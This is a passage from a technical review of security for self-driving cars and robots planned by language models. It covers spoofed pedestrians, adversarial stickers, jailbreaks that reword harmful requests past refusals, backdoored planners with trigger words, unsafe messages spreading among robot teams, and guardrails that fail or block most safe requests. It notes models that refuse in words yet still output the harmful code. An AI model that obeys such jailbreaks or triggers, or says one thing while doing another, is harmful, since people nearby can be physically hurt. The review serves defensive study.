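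In 2,000 simulated scenarios with equal weights, this planner put people outside the car at lower risk than a planner that considered only the car's own risk. The benefit was less clear when measured by the harm from the few accidents that occurred. The simulated traffic didn't react to the car, so Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility principle out of the test. In 2023, the Technical University of Munich said it had validated the planner only in simulation and would next try it on a research vehicle.

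The important limitation for security is that p accounts for uncertainty about where other road users will go but not about whether they exist, so the planner treats every detected person as real.

### The pedestrian who isn't there

A simplified planner that only minimises expected harm shows what can go wrong. A car can either stay in its lane or swerve towards a cyclist. Staying has an expected harm of 0.001. Swerving has a 0.02 probability of hitting the cyclist, with a harm of 0.8, so its expected harm is 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016. The car stays in its lane because that has the lower expected harm.

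Now an attacker makes the car detect a nonexistent pedestrian ahead. The car calculates a 0.3 probability of hitting this person, with a harm of 0.9, which adds 0.27 to the apparent risk of staying.

| Action | Risk the car calculates | Real risk |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.001 + 0.27 = 0.271 | 0.001 |
| Swerve towards the cyclist | 0.016 | 0.016 |

When the car swerves, the real risk rises sixteenfold. The car has obeyed every rule, and an inspector who checked the code, weights and arithmetic would find no fault. Hiding the cyclist from the car could have the same effect, because swerving would then appear to carry no risk.

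The other principles in the Munich planner would probably make the swerve more likely. With the false pedestrian ahead, staying in lane has a higher average risk than swerving, a more unequal distribution of risk and a greater possible harm (0.9 against 0.8). If the maximum acceptable risk is between 0.016 and 0.271, the planner has to reject staying in lane whatever the weights are.

The responsibility principle could help if the false pedestrian seemed to be crossing illegally, but r would have to exceed about 0.94 to keep this car in its lane. An attacker could also exploit the principle by making a real pedestrian on a marked crossing appear to be breaking the rules, so that the planner gives less weight to that person's safety.

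*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) criticises the Munich planner for calculating risk only from the car's point of view. Its alternative also estimates the risk from each other road user's point of view, including how well that person can predict the car's movements. In 683 simulated scenarios, a car that balanced these perspectives accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk itself and reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%. This may well be a fairer way to drive, but all the estimates still come from the car's own perception, so a false pedestrian would distort them too.

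### When a fooled model doesn't fool the car

An attack on a car's perception can hurt people only if it also changes how the car drives. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites earlier work in which attacks made a recognition model miss objects more than 70% of the time but did not change the whole system's behaviour.

In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated this in CARLA. They used three complete driving programs from a public competition, TCP, NEAT and Rails, without changing their code. In each program, a machine-learning model interprets camera images and predicts either a path or driving commands. The researchers knew everything about the models but could alter only what the camera saw. They made some patterns to stop the car and others to steer it into the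 opposing lane or make it miss a turn.

The stopping patterns worked on all three programs. The steering patterns at first failed every time, even though they made the models output the wrong direction. TCP and NEAT both compare the model's output direction with the next point on the satellite-navigation route, and follow the route if the two differ too much. Both also use a PID controller, standard code that converts the planned path into steering commands. When Wong and colleagues switched off the route rules, the attack pushed TCP's car out of its lane, but NEAT's car still turned correctly, probably because of its controller. The researchers calculated that the route rules alone make steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

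Much of the difference comes from the route, which shows where the car should be going. It can therefore expose a false turn but not a false reason to stop, because the route doesn't show real obstacles either. A brief swerve around a false pedestrian is harder to classify because it might stay within the deviation that the route rules allow.

This is good evidence that ordinary code can protect a fooled model, but it comes from three camera-only programs in two simulated locations. The programs date from 2021 and 2022 and, as far as Wong and colleagues know, nobody uses them in real vehicles. The researchers' patterns also couldn't change once in place.

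A more active attack, described in *Beyond Crash* (2026), did better. An attacking car drove in front of the victim and kept changing the pattern on its display as the victim moved. This diverted the victim to the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 simulated routes. The researchers also tried the attack on a small physical car. The attack did not require the victim to break any traffic rules, so a check only for illegal driving would have missed it.

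*Off the Rails* (2026) tested printed patterns against newer planners that use a single model to turn camera images into a trajectory. For one planner, the patterns raised the share of cases with an unsafely short time to collision from 4.9% to 22.8%. They never made any planner leave the road or drive the wrong way. As in the CARLA study, it was easier to make a car misjudge what was in front of it than abandon its route.

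### Tests on cars that people can buy

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four popular car models from 2023 and 2024 by reproducing three published attacks, which use stickers to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from recognition software. Carmakers keep this software secret, so the researchers designed the stickers on two public recognition models and hoped they would also work on the cars.

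In 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public model, the stickers had no effect. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The two successful combinations both hid stop signs from the same car in all three runs.

Wang and colleagues think the cars' memory is one reason for the low rate. After recognising a sign, three of the four cars kept it in memory until they passed its location, even if the researchers had hidden it for a minute. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to succeed every time the car could recognise it, while an attack that creates a false sign has to succeed only once.

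Suppose a car has n independent chances to recognise a sign and the attack succeeds at each with probability s. The probabilities of success are then:

- hiding a real sign: sⁿ
- creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

If a car has 20 chances to detect a sign and remembers any detection, an attack that hides the sign 90% of the time keeps it hidden throughout only 12% of approaches. An attack that creates a false sign 10% of the time succeeds in 88% of approaches. These figures exaggerate the gap because the chances aren't independent in practice. A sticker that works from 30 metres will probably work from 29. But Wang and colleagues found that some hiding attacks with apparent success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less once they accounted for the car's memory of signs it had detected.

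The tests took place in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons at 5 miles an hour, with only three runs for each combination. The researchers didn't try to create false signs, although their analysis suggests this would be easier. The systems they tested display signs to a human driver, and a driverless taxi may work quite differently.

### From the laboratory to the road

A successful laboratory attack shows that a weakness exists, but its success rate in the laboratory is a poor predictor of its success rate on the road. The car's other components may correct the resulting mistake, as the route rules did in CARLA, or the attack may not work on a different recognition model.

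A low average success rate isn't very reassuring either. Someone attacking a particular car will use whatever works on it, and in Wang and colleagues' study, one sticker worked every time on one car. Other cars with the same software probably have the same weakness. One of the successful attacks had worked less than 20% of the time when its inventors tried it on unfamiliar models, so a commercial system can also be easier to fool than an academic one.

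Some research in 2026 used equipment much closer to that in real vehicles. Bhupathiraju and colleagues fooled two commercial stereo cameras. In a real-world driving test, a half-second attack triggered emergency braking in a popular autonomous-driving framework, and in simulation the attack worked at up to 40 kilometres an hour. None of the 2026 experiments described here involved attacking a robotaxi in service with all its sensors. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, also lists limited real-world testing as a major gap. The chance that a determined attacker could make a robotaxi swerve into a cyclist is therefore unknown, and makers shouldn't treat it as zero.

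### Comparing sensors

The most obvious defence is to use several kinds of sensor. A printed picture of a pedestrian might fool a camera, but LiDAR would detect only a flat surface. *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion* (Weißenberg, 2026) reports that Tesla relies on cameras alone while Waymo and most other makers combine sensor types, though neither approach reliably recognises unusual scenes.

Designers have to decide which sensor the car should trust when its sensors disagree. If the car accepts an object that any one sensor reports, an attacker can create a false pedestrian by fooling the weakest sensor. If it requires two sensors to agree, an attacker can hide a real pedestrian by blinding one of them. Most designers would rather have the car brake for a false pedestrian than hit a real one, so they have good reason to accept a single report, even though this leaves the car open to the first attack.

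An attacker can also fool several sensors at once. Khan, Islam and Hasan simulated an attack that combined an infrared laser with false LiDAR signals, creating a fake object that the car's software accepted with high confidence. They warn that few defences check whether data from different sensors are consistent. Still, coordinating two attacks on a moving car must be harder than carrying out one, so extra sensors are worth having even if they don't prevent every attack.

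### Time, maps and plausibility

Real objects don't usually appear from nowhere or jump sideways. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) cites several detectors that look for such inconsistencies over time, including one that compares individual LiDAR points. These detectors should catch many crude attacks. But a child who runs out from behind a van also appears suddenly, and waiting for more evidence would delay braking.

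A car can use a map to detect a missing or new stop sign, but a map can't confirm that a pedestrian is there, and it may be out of date at roadworks. The car must also know where it is on the map. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide et al., 2026) presents a stronger laser attack on LiDAR positioning that works in cities and indoors. It also presents a defence that detected the attack and limited the error by comparing the LiDAR position with an estimate from motion sensors inside the vehicle. These sensors are a good check because an outside laser can't directly change what they measure, although their own errors build up over time.

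Plausibility checks reject reports that seem physically impossible, such as a car accelerating faster than any car can, but a careful attacker can keep false reports within physical limits. The false reports in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* shifted vehicles' reported positions by half a metre at most, which is plausible but enough to put a car in the wrong lane.

Designers can also train a separate model to recognise attacks. *AD²* (2026) presents a detector for interference with camera signals, but tests it on the assumption that attackers don't know about it. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of open design suggests assuming that they do. Designers could also train the main recognition model on misleading patterns, but many practitioners surveyed in *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing* (2025) objected that this takes a lot of computing power and can cause delays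 that are too long for a moving car.

These checks do little against a sign with instructions written on it, because the sign is real and every sensor may detect it correctly. A household robot could obey only people it recognises, but Burbano and colleagues point out that this doesn't work on a public street. A car that ignored all text would also ignore a road worker's handwritten sign. They conclude that the machine has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate in its situation. In their robot test, a simple distance sensor that could stop the motors on its own would have helped, since the obstacle was straight ahead. A guardrail that judges the situation from the same camera images might be misled by the sign too.

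### Limiting what one doubtful object can do

Since some false objects will get through, the planner needs to allow for them. It could multiply each object's risk by e, the probability that the object exists. In the example, the apparent risk of staying in lane becomes 0.001 + 0.27e. This exceeds the risk of swerving when e is more than about 0.056, so the car still swerves if it estimates even a 6% chance that the pedestrian is real. That is the right decision if its probabilities are accurate, but an attacker is trying to make them wrong, and raising one to 6% may not be difficult.

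A stricter approach is to cap the risk that an unconfirmed object can shift onto other people. The car could brake in its lane for an object that only one sensor had detected, but couldn't use it to justify adding more than, say, 0.005 to anyone else's risk. The swerve would add about 0.015 to the cyclist's risk, so the planner would rule it out. Suppose that braking reduces the probability of hitting a real pedestrian to 0.1 and the harm to 0.5. Ignoring the danger from traffic behind, the real risks are then:

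| Action | If the pedestrian is real | If the pedestrian is false |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve towards the cyclist | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Brake in lane | 0.051 | 0.001 |

The cap protects the cyclist from a false pedestrian, but it more than triples the total risk when the pedestrian is real. With these numbers, it reduces average risk only if fewer than 30% of unconfirmed objects are real. Designers would need to measure how often their sensors disagree about real people before choosing a cap. They would also have to consider that an attacker could blind one sensor so that a real pedestrian counts as unconfirmed.

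There is also a moral argument for a cap. The cyclist is certainly there and has done nothing wrong, so it seems unfair to endanger them for somebody who may not exist. The Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk doesn't offer this protection, because it applies to the total regardless of how good the evidence is.

Driving more slowly where sensors often disagree would give the car more time to confirm what it has detected and reduce the harm if it is wrong, whether the attacker has faked a pedestrian or hidden a real one.

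## Guarding robots that plan with language models

Someone may be able to word a request so that a robot's planner causes harm, even if the robot perceives its surroundings accurately. Makers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and this works well against plainly worded ones. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, tested a planner based on OpenAI's GPT-4o and found that such requests succeeded only 1.3% of the time. After a program reworded the requests to get past the model's training, 92.3% succeeded.

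Designers therefore can't rely on the model's own refusals. They can add a guardrail, a check outside the planner that inspects instructions, plans or actions and blocks unsafe ones. Guardrails differ widely in how much harm they prevent, and some block so many harmless requests that few owners would keep them switched on.

### Why training a model to refuse isn't enough

Most refusal training concerns text. Instructions for making a bomb are dangerous wherever they appear, so a model can learn to recognise them from the words alone. A robot's plan is harder to judge because the danger often depends on the scene and on earlier actions, as with the chair left in a dark corridor. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later serves coffee in it. If the robot does other chores in between, each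 step looks like ordinary housework, and a model can spot the danger only by keeping track of what is in the cup.

A model's words and actions can also differ. The survey by Huang and colleagues describes models that refuse a command in words but still output the code that carries it out, and the motors respond only to the code.

Robots are in one respect harder to attack than chatbots, because an attack succeeds only if the robot can carry out the harmful plan. According to the survey, many tricks that fool chatbots produce plans that the robot can't carry out, because they contain logical errors or call functions that don't exist. This protection is accidental and will probably weaken as planners improve.

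### How attackers reach the planner

Anyone who can speak or type to a robot can attempt an instruction attack, and text displayed where the robot can see it can have the same effect. In 2024, a program called RoboPAIR automated the search for wording that gets past a robot's refusals. With it, researchers could make even commercial robots collide with people or block emergency exits. The researchers who created RoboPAIR later built RoboGuard, one of the best-known guardrails.

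An attacker who has planted a backdoor in a planner doesn't need persuasive prompts. In *MuTRAP*, accepted for the 2026 robotics conference IROS, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) at Binghamton University in New York planted backdoors in planners for household robots. Robot companies often run a general language model on a central server and specialise it for kitchens or warehouses by adding a small set of tuned numbers. The researchers corrupted only these added numbers.

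In tests with seven language models, the corrupted planner produced the harmful steps at least 97% of the time when an instruction contained a trigger word. Without a trigger, it behaved safely more than 99% of the time and completed simulated chores about as often as an uncorrupted planner. A trigger in a request to serve an apple made a real robot use a toy knife on a toy hand.

In *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026), Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, considers the attack practical because many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use one trained by a third party. Patel also notes that the researchers had compromised the model beforehand, so the demonstration doesn't mean a stray word can make an ordinary robot dangerous.

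Robots that work in teams can also pass harmful instructions to one another. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Propagating Unsafe Actions in LLM Controlled Multi-Robot Collaboration via Single Robot Compromise*, simulated robots that patrolled a warehouse, worked in a hospital and escorted dangerous cargo. Each robot had its own language-model planner, and the robots coordinated through messages in ordinary language. The attacker could talk to only one robot. That robot directly triggered 320 of the 832 unsafe events, while messages forwarded by other robots triggered the remaining 512 (61.5%). About one in ten events occurred at least five steps along the chain of messages.

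GPT-5.1 scored 100 out of 100 for resisting harmful instructions in a separate test on its own, but in the warehouse it scored 0.62 for infectiousness, a measure from 0 to 1 of how far unsafe behaviour spread to the other robots. The robots' main protection was the safety rules in their prompts, so the study doesn't show how well a separate guardrail would have contained the attack.

Digital signatures wouldn't have stopped these messages, because they genuinely came from teammates. A robot should treat a teammate's message as cautiously as it would a stranger's. Every robot in the team needs a guardrail, including those that never meet the public.

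### How RoboGuard works

RoboGuard checks a robot's plan before the robot carries it out. The process has four steps:

1. Before the robot enters service, its designers write safety rules in English and list the actions the robot can take. In the main tests, the rules were to respect privacy, not to harm anyone physically and to avoid hazardous areas.
2. As the robot moves around, its mapping software updates a world model, which lists places and objects and records how they connect.
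3. A second language model works out what each rule requires in the current scene and writes the answer in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. RoboGuard shields this model from the user's instruction, so an attacker's wording can't influence it directly.
4. An ordinary program converts the requirements into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, and runs the plan through it one action at a time. If the plan finishes in an accepting state, the robot may carry it out. Otherwise, RoboGuard replaces it with behaviour that meets the requirements.

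Suppose a robot can go to only two rooms, an office and a stairwell. In temporal logic, G means "always", F means "at some later point" and ¬ means "not". If the world model shows a chemical spill in the stairwell, the shielded model should write:

G ¬goto(stairwell)

This forbids the robot from ever going there. Now suppose there is no spill, but the stairwell is the fire exit. The robot may pass through it but mustn't stay and block it, so the requirement becomes:

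G (goto(stairwell) → F goto(office))

Whenever the robot goes to the stairwell, it must later go to the office. The automaton for this requirement has two states, "clear" and "blocking". It starts in "clear", which is the accepting state. Going to the stairwell switches it to "blocking", and going to the office switches it back.

| Plan | Verdict if there is a spill in the stairwell | Verdict if the stairwell is a fire exit with no spill |
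|---|---|---|
| Go to the office | Accept | Accept |
| Go to the stairwell, then the office | Reject | Accept |
| Go to the office, then the stairwell | Reject | Reject |

The last two plans contain the same actions, but only one would leave the robot blocking the fire exit. A check that examined each action without regard to order couldn't tell them apart.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final step always produces a plan that meets the written requirements, whatever the planner proposes. The proof doesn't cover whether those requirements express the English rules correctly, which depends on the shielded model and the world model.

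### What tests of RoboGuard found

Ravichandran and colleagues tested seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including entering a keep-out zone, spying on someone and driving into a person. They worded each in ten ways and tried each wording in three simulated settings, for 210 trials per attack. RoboGuard cut RoboPAIR's success rate from 92.3% to 2.3%. When the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state, including its requirements and world model, the rate was 5.2%. The robot still completed all the harmless tasks in the test.

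They also tried RoboPAIR on a real wheeled robot. All 35 harmful requests succeeded without RoboGuard and none succeeded with it, although 35 trials can't establish that the true rate is zero. In one trial, the robot was told to find and hit a person, but its world model contained no people at first. RoboGuard let the robot explore. When the robot found someone, RoboGuard wrote a new requirement and stopped it from driving at them.

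In the simulated office building, 4.3% of attacks succeeded when the shielded model worked through each rule step by step, compared with 12.8% when it wrote the requirements straight away. Some failures came from objects with more than one use, such as a hammer, which can be a tool or a weapon.

Like other checks that depend on a world model, RoboGuard can't react to a danger the sensors missed, such as the spill in the stairwell. An attacker's words could also get past RoboGuard through the world model, if the mapping software read a sign and copied its text into an object's name.

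In *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots*, Taheri, Taban and colleagues (2026) reran RoboGuard on its developers' set of harmful requests. RoboPAIR succeeded in 5.7% of cases, or 10% when the attacker could see RoboGuard's internal state. Every harmful plan that RoboGuard accepted was due to a mistake in the requirements. In one example, an instruction included leaving an oven on with its door open. The model wrote a requirement that the robot never switch the oven *off*, so the automaton accepted the dangerous plan.

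In another example, the attacker wanted the robot to unplug a carbon monoxide detector and put it on a closet shelf. The model forbade switching the detector off but not removing it, and required the robot to put it on the shelf. A model that hadn't received the attacker's instruction seems unlikely to have written that requirement, so the rerun may not have shielded the model from the instruction as the original design does.

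Taheri and colleagues were developing a rival system, RuleGraph, which drops the harmful parts of an instruction and carries out the rest. They tested both systems on 97 long instructions, most of which mixed legitimate tasks with an attack. RuleGraph blocked every attack and handled 83.5% of the instructions correctly. RoboGuard let through 9.3% of the attacks and handled only 16.5% of the instructions correctly. It often failed because it accepted or rejected an instruction as a whole.

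RuleGraph probably takes much longer than RoboGuard, since it prepares and checks a plan for each relevant rule before merging them. But other guardrails could adopt one of its features with very little added time. The planner explains why its plan is safe, but the model that judges the plan doesn't see this explanation, so a persuasive excuse can't influence the verdict.

### An independent comparison

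Developers tend to test a guardrail on the kinds of robot and hazard they designed it for. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (October 2026), Wang, Wang and colleagues compared six guardrails under the same conditions. They gave 300 safe and 300 unsafe instructions to a simulated household robot with 17 skills. The unsafe instructions covered ten types of risk, including fire, electric shock and poisoning. They disguised these instructions with five published attacks, including RoboPAIR, and counted a case as harmful only if the robot caused the harm in the simulator.

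The table gives results for two planners, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2. The harm figures are averages over the five attacks. The versions of Llama Guard and EMBGuard shown here check only the text of the instruction.

| Guardrail | What it checks | How it decides | Harm with GPT-4o | Harm with DeepSeek | Safe requests blocked with DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 47.7% | 41.9% | – |
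| AgentSpec | Each action | Fixed rules | 35.6% | 31.6% | 3.7% |
| RoboGuard | Plan | Temporal logic written by a language model | 23.9% | 23.7% | 3.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Instruction | Trained classifier | 20.1% | 17.7% | 2.7% |
| EMBGuard | Instruction | Trained classifier | 19.7% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| MADRA | Instruction | Debate between language models | 13.4% | 24.6% | 5.7% |
| RoboSafe | Each action | Safety conditions written by a language model | 5.8% | 15.1% | 74.9% |

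RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but with GPT-4o it blocked 91% of safe requests. The robot completed 11.3% of its safe tasks, compared with 64.8% without a guardrail.

RoboSafe's low harm figure is also weak evidence that it detects danger. It intervened in 92.8% of attacks and 91% of safe requests, so it barely distinguished between them. A guardrail that blocked 91% of requests at random would reduce harm to about 4.3% (0.09 × 47.7%), slightly less than RoboSafe's 5.8%. This comparison is rough because RoboSafe can also correct a plan and let the robot continue. Even so, Llama Guard distinguished attacks from safe requests far better, blocking 60% of attacks and only 2.7% of safe requests.

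RoboGuard's result is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues report that it didn't intervene in 82% of attacks with GPT-4o, yet harm fell by half, which they attribute to RoboGuard making the robot revise its plans. But if it intervened in only 18% of attacks, it couldn't have prevented harm in a further 24% of all cases. The benchmark may not have counted every revised plan as an intervention.

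### Why the two studies of RoboGuard disagree

RoboGuard stopped nearly all the attacks in its developers' tests but prevented only half the harm in the benchmark. Both studies used GPT-4o as the planner, so the planner doesn't explain the difference. The choice of attack doesn't explain it either, because RoboGuard reduced harm in the benchmark only from 49.7% to 29.4% against RoboPAIR alone.

The studies also measured success differently. In the original tests, an attack succeeded if the robot adopted a harmful plan, whereas the benchmark required the harm to happen. This helps to explain why attacks on unguarded robots succeeded 92.3% of the time in the original tests and 47.7% in the benchmark. But the stricter definition should have made RoboGuard look better in the benchmark, so it doesn't explain why RoboGuard looked worse there.

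The most likely explanation is the difference in tasks. The original robot mainly drove around and inspected things, so the shielded model could prevent many harms by forbidding it to visit a particular place. A household robot can also open, fill and switch on objects, and the danger often comes from a combination, such as a metal fork in a microwave. General rules about privacy, injury and hazardous areas may also not cover damage to property. Taheri and colleagues measured 9.3% on household tasks and 5.7% on the original tasks, which supports this explanation.

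The developers' results are probably the better guide for a robot that only drives around an office, while the benchmark is more relevant for one that cooks or handles medicine.

Neither study used today's best models, which may be harder to fool. Newer models could also improve guardrails such as RoboGuard, which rely on a language model to write their requirements. However, GPT-5.1's result in the warehouse suggests that a model with better refusals will not necessarily make the whole system safe.

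### Why camera images made some guardrails worse

Llama Guard and EMBGuard can also use the robot's camera image, but adding it made both guardrails worse at stopping attacks, even though danger depends on the scene. With GPT-4o as the planner, adding the image to EMBGuard's instruction check raised the rate of harm from 19.7% to 32.4%. The image also made the guardrails less effective when they checked plans, and when DeepSeek was the planner.

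The attackers hadn't tampered with the images. Wang and colleagues suggest that the images pushed the guardrail towards a verdict of "safe", despite the dangerous words, because they mostly showed an ordinary home. Adding the image also reduced the share of safe requests that Llama Guard blocked when checking plans, from 21.7% to 11.7%. The images seem to have made the guardrails more lenient in general, without helping them much to recognise danger.

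Wang and colleagues recommend giving the text more weight or checking the two sources against each other, instead of simply feeding both to the model.

### Checking instructions, plans or single actions

A guardrail that checks instructions can respond quickly because it runs before the planner starts. Llama Guard's instruction check stopped attacks within 2% to 6% of the time the unguarded robot would have spent on the task. Its plan check took 30% to 88% of that time because it had to wait for the planner to finish.

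The instruction check also raised fewer false alarms. With GPT-4o, it blocked 2.7% of safe requests, while the plan check blocked 21.7%. Wang and colleagues think this is because a detailed plan contains actions that look risky out of context. For example, a request to make toast sounds harmless, but the plan involves a knife and a hot appliance.

However, an instruction check is more vulnerable to clever wording than a plan check. Llama Guard's instruction check missed 15% to 67% of attacks, depending on how the attacker disguised the request, while its plan check missed 41% to 48%. EMBGuard missed 8% to 65% when checking instructions and 35% to 43% when checking plans. A plan to start a fire probably looks much the same whatever wording produced it. An attacker will use whichever disguise works best, so the worst results matter most, and by that measure plan checks are stronger.

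Plan checks are also more likely than instruction checks to catch backdoors. If the trigger is an unfamiliar word in a request for an apple, an instruction check may find nothing harmful, but the plan still has to include the knife and the hand. Likewise, if a compromised teammate sends a message after the instruction check, any harmful action it causes still has to appear in the plan.

A check on each action can use the latest information about the room, but it may stop a harmful sequence only after the robot has carried out part of it, such as switching on the stove. It also needs a record of earlier actions to recognise such a sequence.

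The Binghamton group designed PROTEA to keep such a record. It first removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room. A language model then judges each action in turn, using the current state of the room and a list of earlier actions. If the action seems safe, the model predicts in a separate call how it will change the room, and PROTEA stores the result. When the robot reaches for the cup to serve coffee, the record should show that the cup contains bleach. The judge doesn't receive the user's instruction, so a trigger word in the instruction wouldn't reach it, but PROTEA still depends on the judge being trustworthy.

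Altaweel and colleagues tested this by adding harmful steps to ordinary household plans, sometimes scattering them among unrelated steps. They compared PROTEA with having the same model read the whole plan once. For each method, the table gives the share of harmful plans it caught and the share of the plans it flagged that were harmful.

| Judge | Caught, whole plan | Caught, PROTEA | Really harmful, whole plan | Really harmful, PROTEA |
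|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

PROTEA caught no more harmful plans overall with these models, which the researchers describe as reasoning step by step, and it raised more false alarms. The models began flagging innocent actions, such as walking towards a bin. PROTEA helped three other models that often missed harm when they read the whole plan. Two of them had caught only about half the harmful plans, and PROTEA substantially improved their results even when the harmful steps were far apart.

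A designer with a good reasoning model should therefore probably start by checking whole plans. Step-by-step checks are still useful when the room may change while the robot is working, because a check made beforehand can't account for those changes. The researchers wrote the harmful steps themselves, so the test doesn't directly measure how well PROTEA detects plans from their own backdoored planners.

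### Models that output movements directly

Some robots have no written plan to check, because a vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction directly into movement commands, such as how far to move the gripper. Many of these models also use the robot's joint positions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes three main parts: an encoder that converts images into numbers, a language model that combines these with the instruction, and a decoder that produces the movement commands.

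RoboGuard's automaton can't do much with a command to move the gripper two centimetres to the left. There is also less time to check such commands, because a robot arm may need several every second. In the benchmark, RoboGuard spent an average of 7.6 seconds on each safe task and RoboSafe spent 22.8 seconds. Li and colleagues warn that a correct intervention can come too late to help, and that small errors can build up over a long series of movements.

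These models can also have backdoors. Developers train them on demonstrations from many sources, and one major collection contains about a million from 21 institutions. According to The Robot Report, researchers presented a backdoor called BadVLA at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. It changed the path of a robot's movements when a trigger was present but otherwise left the robot's performance largely intact.

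Instruction attacks on these models don't need to mention harm. Taheri and colleagues describe earlier work in which extra text made a model output movements the attacker had chosen. A guardrail that checks the instruction for harmful meaning could easily miss such text.

Designers can instead put a filter between the model and the motors. Taheri and colleagues describe one called VLSA, which represents the robot's hand and nearby obstacles as simple rounded shapes and corrects a movement only when a collision is imminent. It uses a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the limit of safety. The filter chooses the movement closest to the model's proposal that satisfies:

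rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

The constant α determines how quickly the robot may approach the limit. Suppose the robot's hand must stay at least 0.1 metres from a person who is standing still. If d is the distance between them, then h = d − 0.1, and the hand's speed towards the person can't exceed α × (d − 0.1). With α set to 2 per second, the hand can approach at up to 1 metre per second when it is 0.6 metres away and 0.2 metres per second when it is 0.2 metres away, and it can't move any closer at 0.1 metres.

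The filter works no matter how an attacker has corrupted the model, provided that it has the person's correct location and the attacker can't access the filter. But it protects only against collisions, so a robot could still serve someone a cup of bleach smoothly and at a safe distance.

To prevent that kind of harm, designers can divide the work between two models. A planner writes readable steps, a guardrail checks them, and the movement model carries out one approved step at a time. This makes plan checks possible again, but a movement model with a backdoor could still depart from the step it received.

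### Choosing a guardrail

The choice of safeguard depends first on what the robot can do. If the only serious danger is that it could hit people, a speed limit and a collision filter will protect them better than a language model that judges its plans. If it handles medicine, heat or chemicals, it needs a check that accounts for the objects involved and the order of its actions.

How often a guardrail raises false alarms may determine whether people keep using it. If a care home gave its robot 100 harmless requests a day, the DeepSeek results suggest that RoboGuard would block about 3 of them, EMBGuard's instruction check 18 and RoboSafe 75. Staff would probably get used to overriding a guardrail that often blocked harmless requests, and might then override it during an attack.

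The acceptable delay depends on the task. The robot can spend eight seconds checking a plan to fetch a resident's blanket, but it must decide faster whether to catch someone who is falling. Llama Guard and EMBGuard took less than a second per task, and AgentSpec's fixed rules took almost no time. But AgentSpec reduced harm by only about a quarter, because fixed rules stop only the dangers that the people who wrote them thought of.

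A reasonable combination for the care robot would be a fast instruction check, a plan check by a shielded model and physical limits near the motors. The two language-based checks should use different models to avoid shared weaknesses. Designers should measure the checks' combined false alarms, since each will block some requests that the other allows.

RoboGuard's mistake with the oven suggests that designers could also write the logical requirements for the worst known dangers by hand and test them in advance, leaving the language model to deal only with unexpected situations. These requirements could include the rule about refusals, so that if the world model recorded that a resident had refused a medicine, the robot could not give it until the resident agreed.

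Text-only Llama Guard had one of the best balances between preventing harm and allowing safe requests, but about 40% of the harm still occurred. Designers should therefore also limit what the planner can ask the robot to do. A robot that delivers blankets doesn't need a command for switching on an oven. Without that command, an attacker who gets past every guardrail still can't use the robot to start a fire with an oven.

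## Choosing what the machine does when its ethical check fails or is exploited

Any of these checks can stop working, so designers have to decide in advance what the machine will do then. In 2016, Vanderelst and Winfield imagined a robot that must authenticate its ethical rules with a secure server and is disabled if authentication fails. In Winfield's 2018 article for Robohub, the same failure disables only the robot's ethics, and the robot keeps operating without them.

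The 2016 robot halts when a check fails (fail-stop), while the 2018 robot carries on without the check (fail-open). Winfield doesn't explain the change, but it fits the article's main concern. If reversed rules are more dangerous than no rules, switching off doubtful rules makes some sense.

### How an attacker exploits each response

Attackers can make the check fail without stealing the authentication keys or altering any files, by jamming the robot's connection or overloading the server. Every robot that loses contact then halts if it is fail-stop, or runs without its ethical rules if it is fail-open.

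Losing the ethical layer is tolerable in a fail-open robot if the rules only make it more helpful, but dangerous if they prevent harm. The shell-game assistant would merely stop helping. The care robot would lose the check that blocks the wrong pills, so nothing further would stop an attacker who had also manipulated its planner.

Designers can avoid part of this dilemma by having the robot treat a failed check differently from an unreachable server. If the server reports that the rules don't match the approved version, somebody has probably changed them. If the server doesn't respond, the robot may just be somewhere without a signal, such as a basement. The robot can still check the signature on its rules offline, and it could carry a signed approval that remains valid for, say, 24 hours.

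Suppose a fleet has 1,000 robots, and each renews its approval once a day at a different time. If an attacker blocks the server, about 42 robots lose their approval each hour, which gives the maker time to respond before most of them stop. However, a robot could keep using withdrawn rules for up to a day.

### Harmless objects that stop a car

An attacker can also exploit the caution of a check that is working correctly. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) searched for the weakest reasons that would make a car stop. They assumed the attacker could use only ordinary things, such as cardboard boxes, parked bicycles or a normally driven car, and couldn't block the road.

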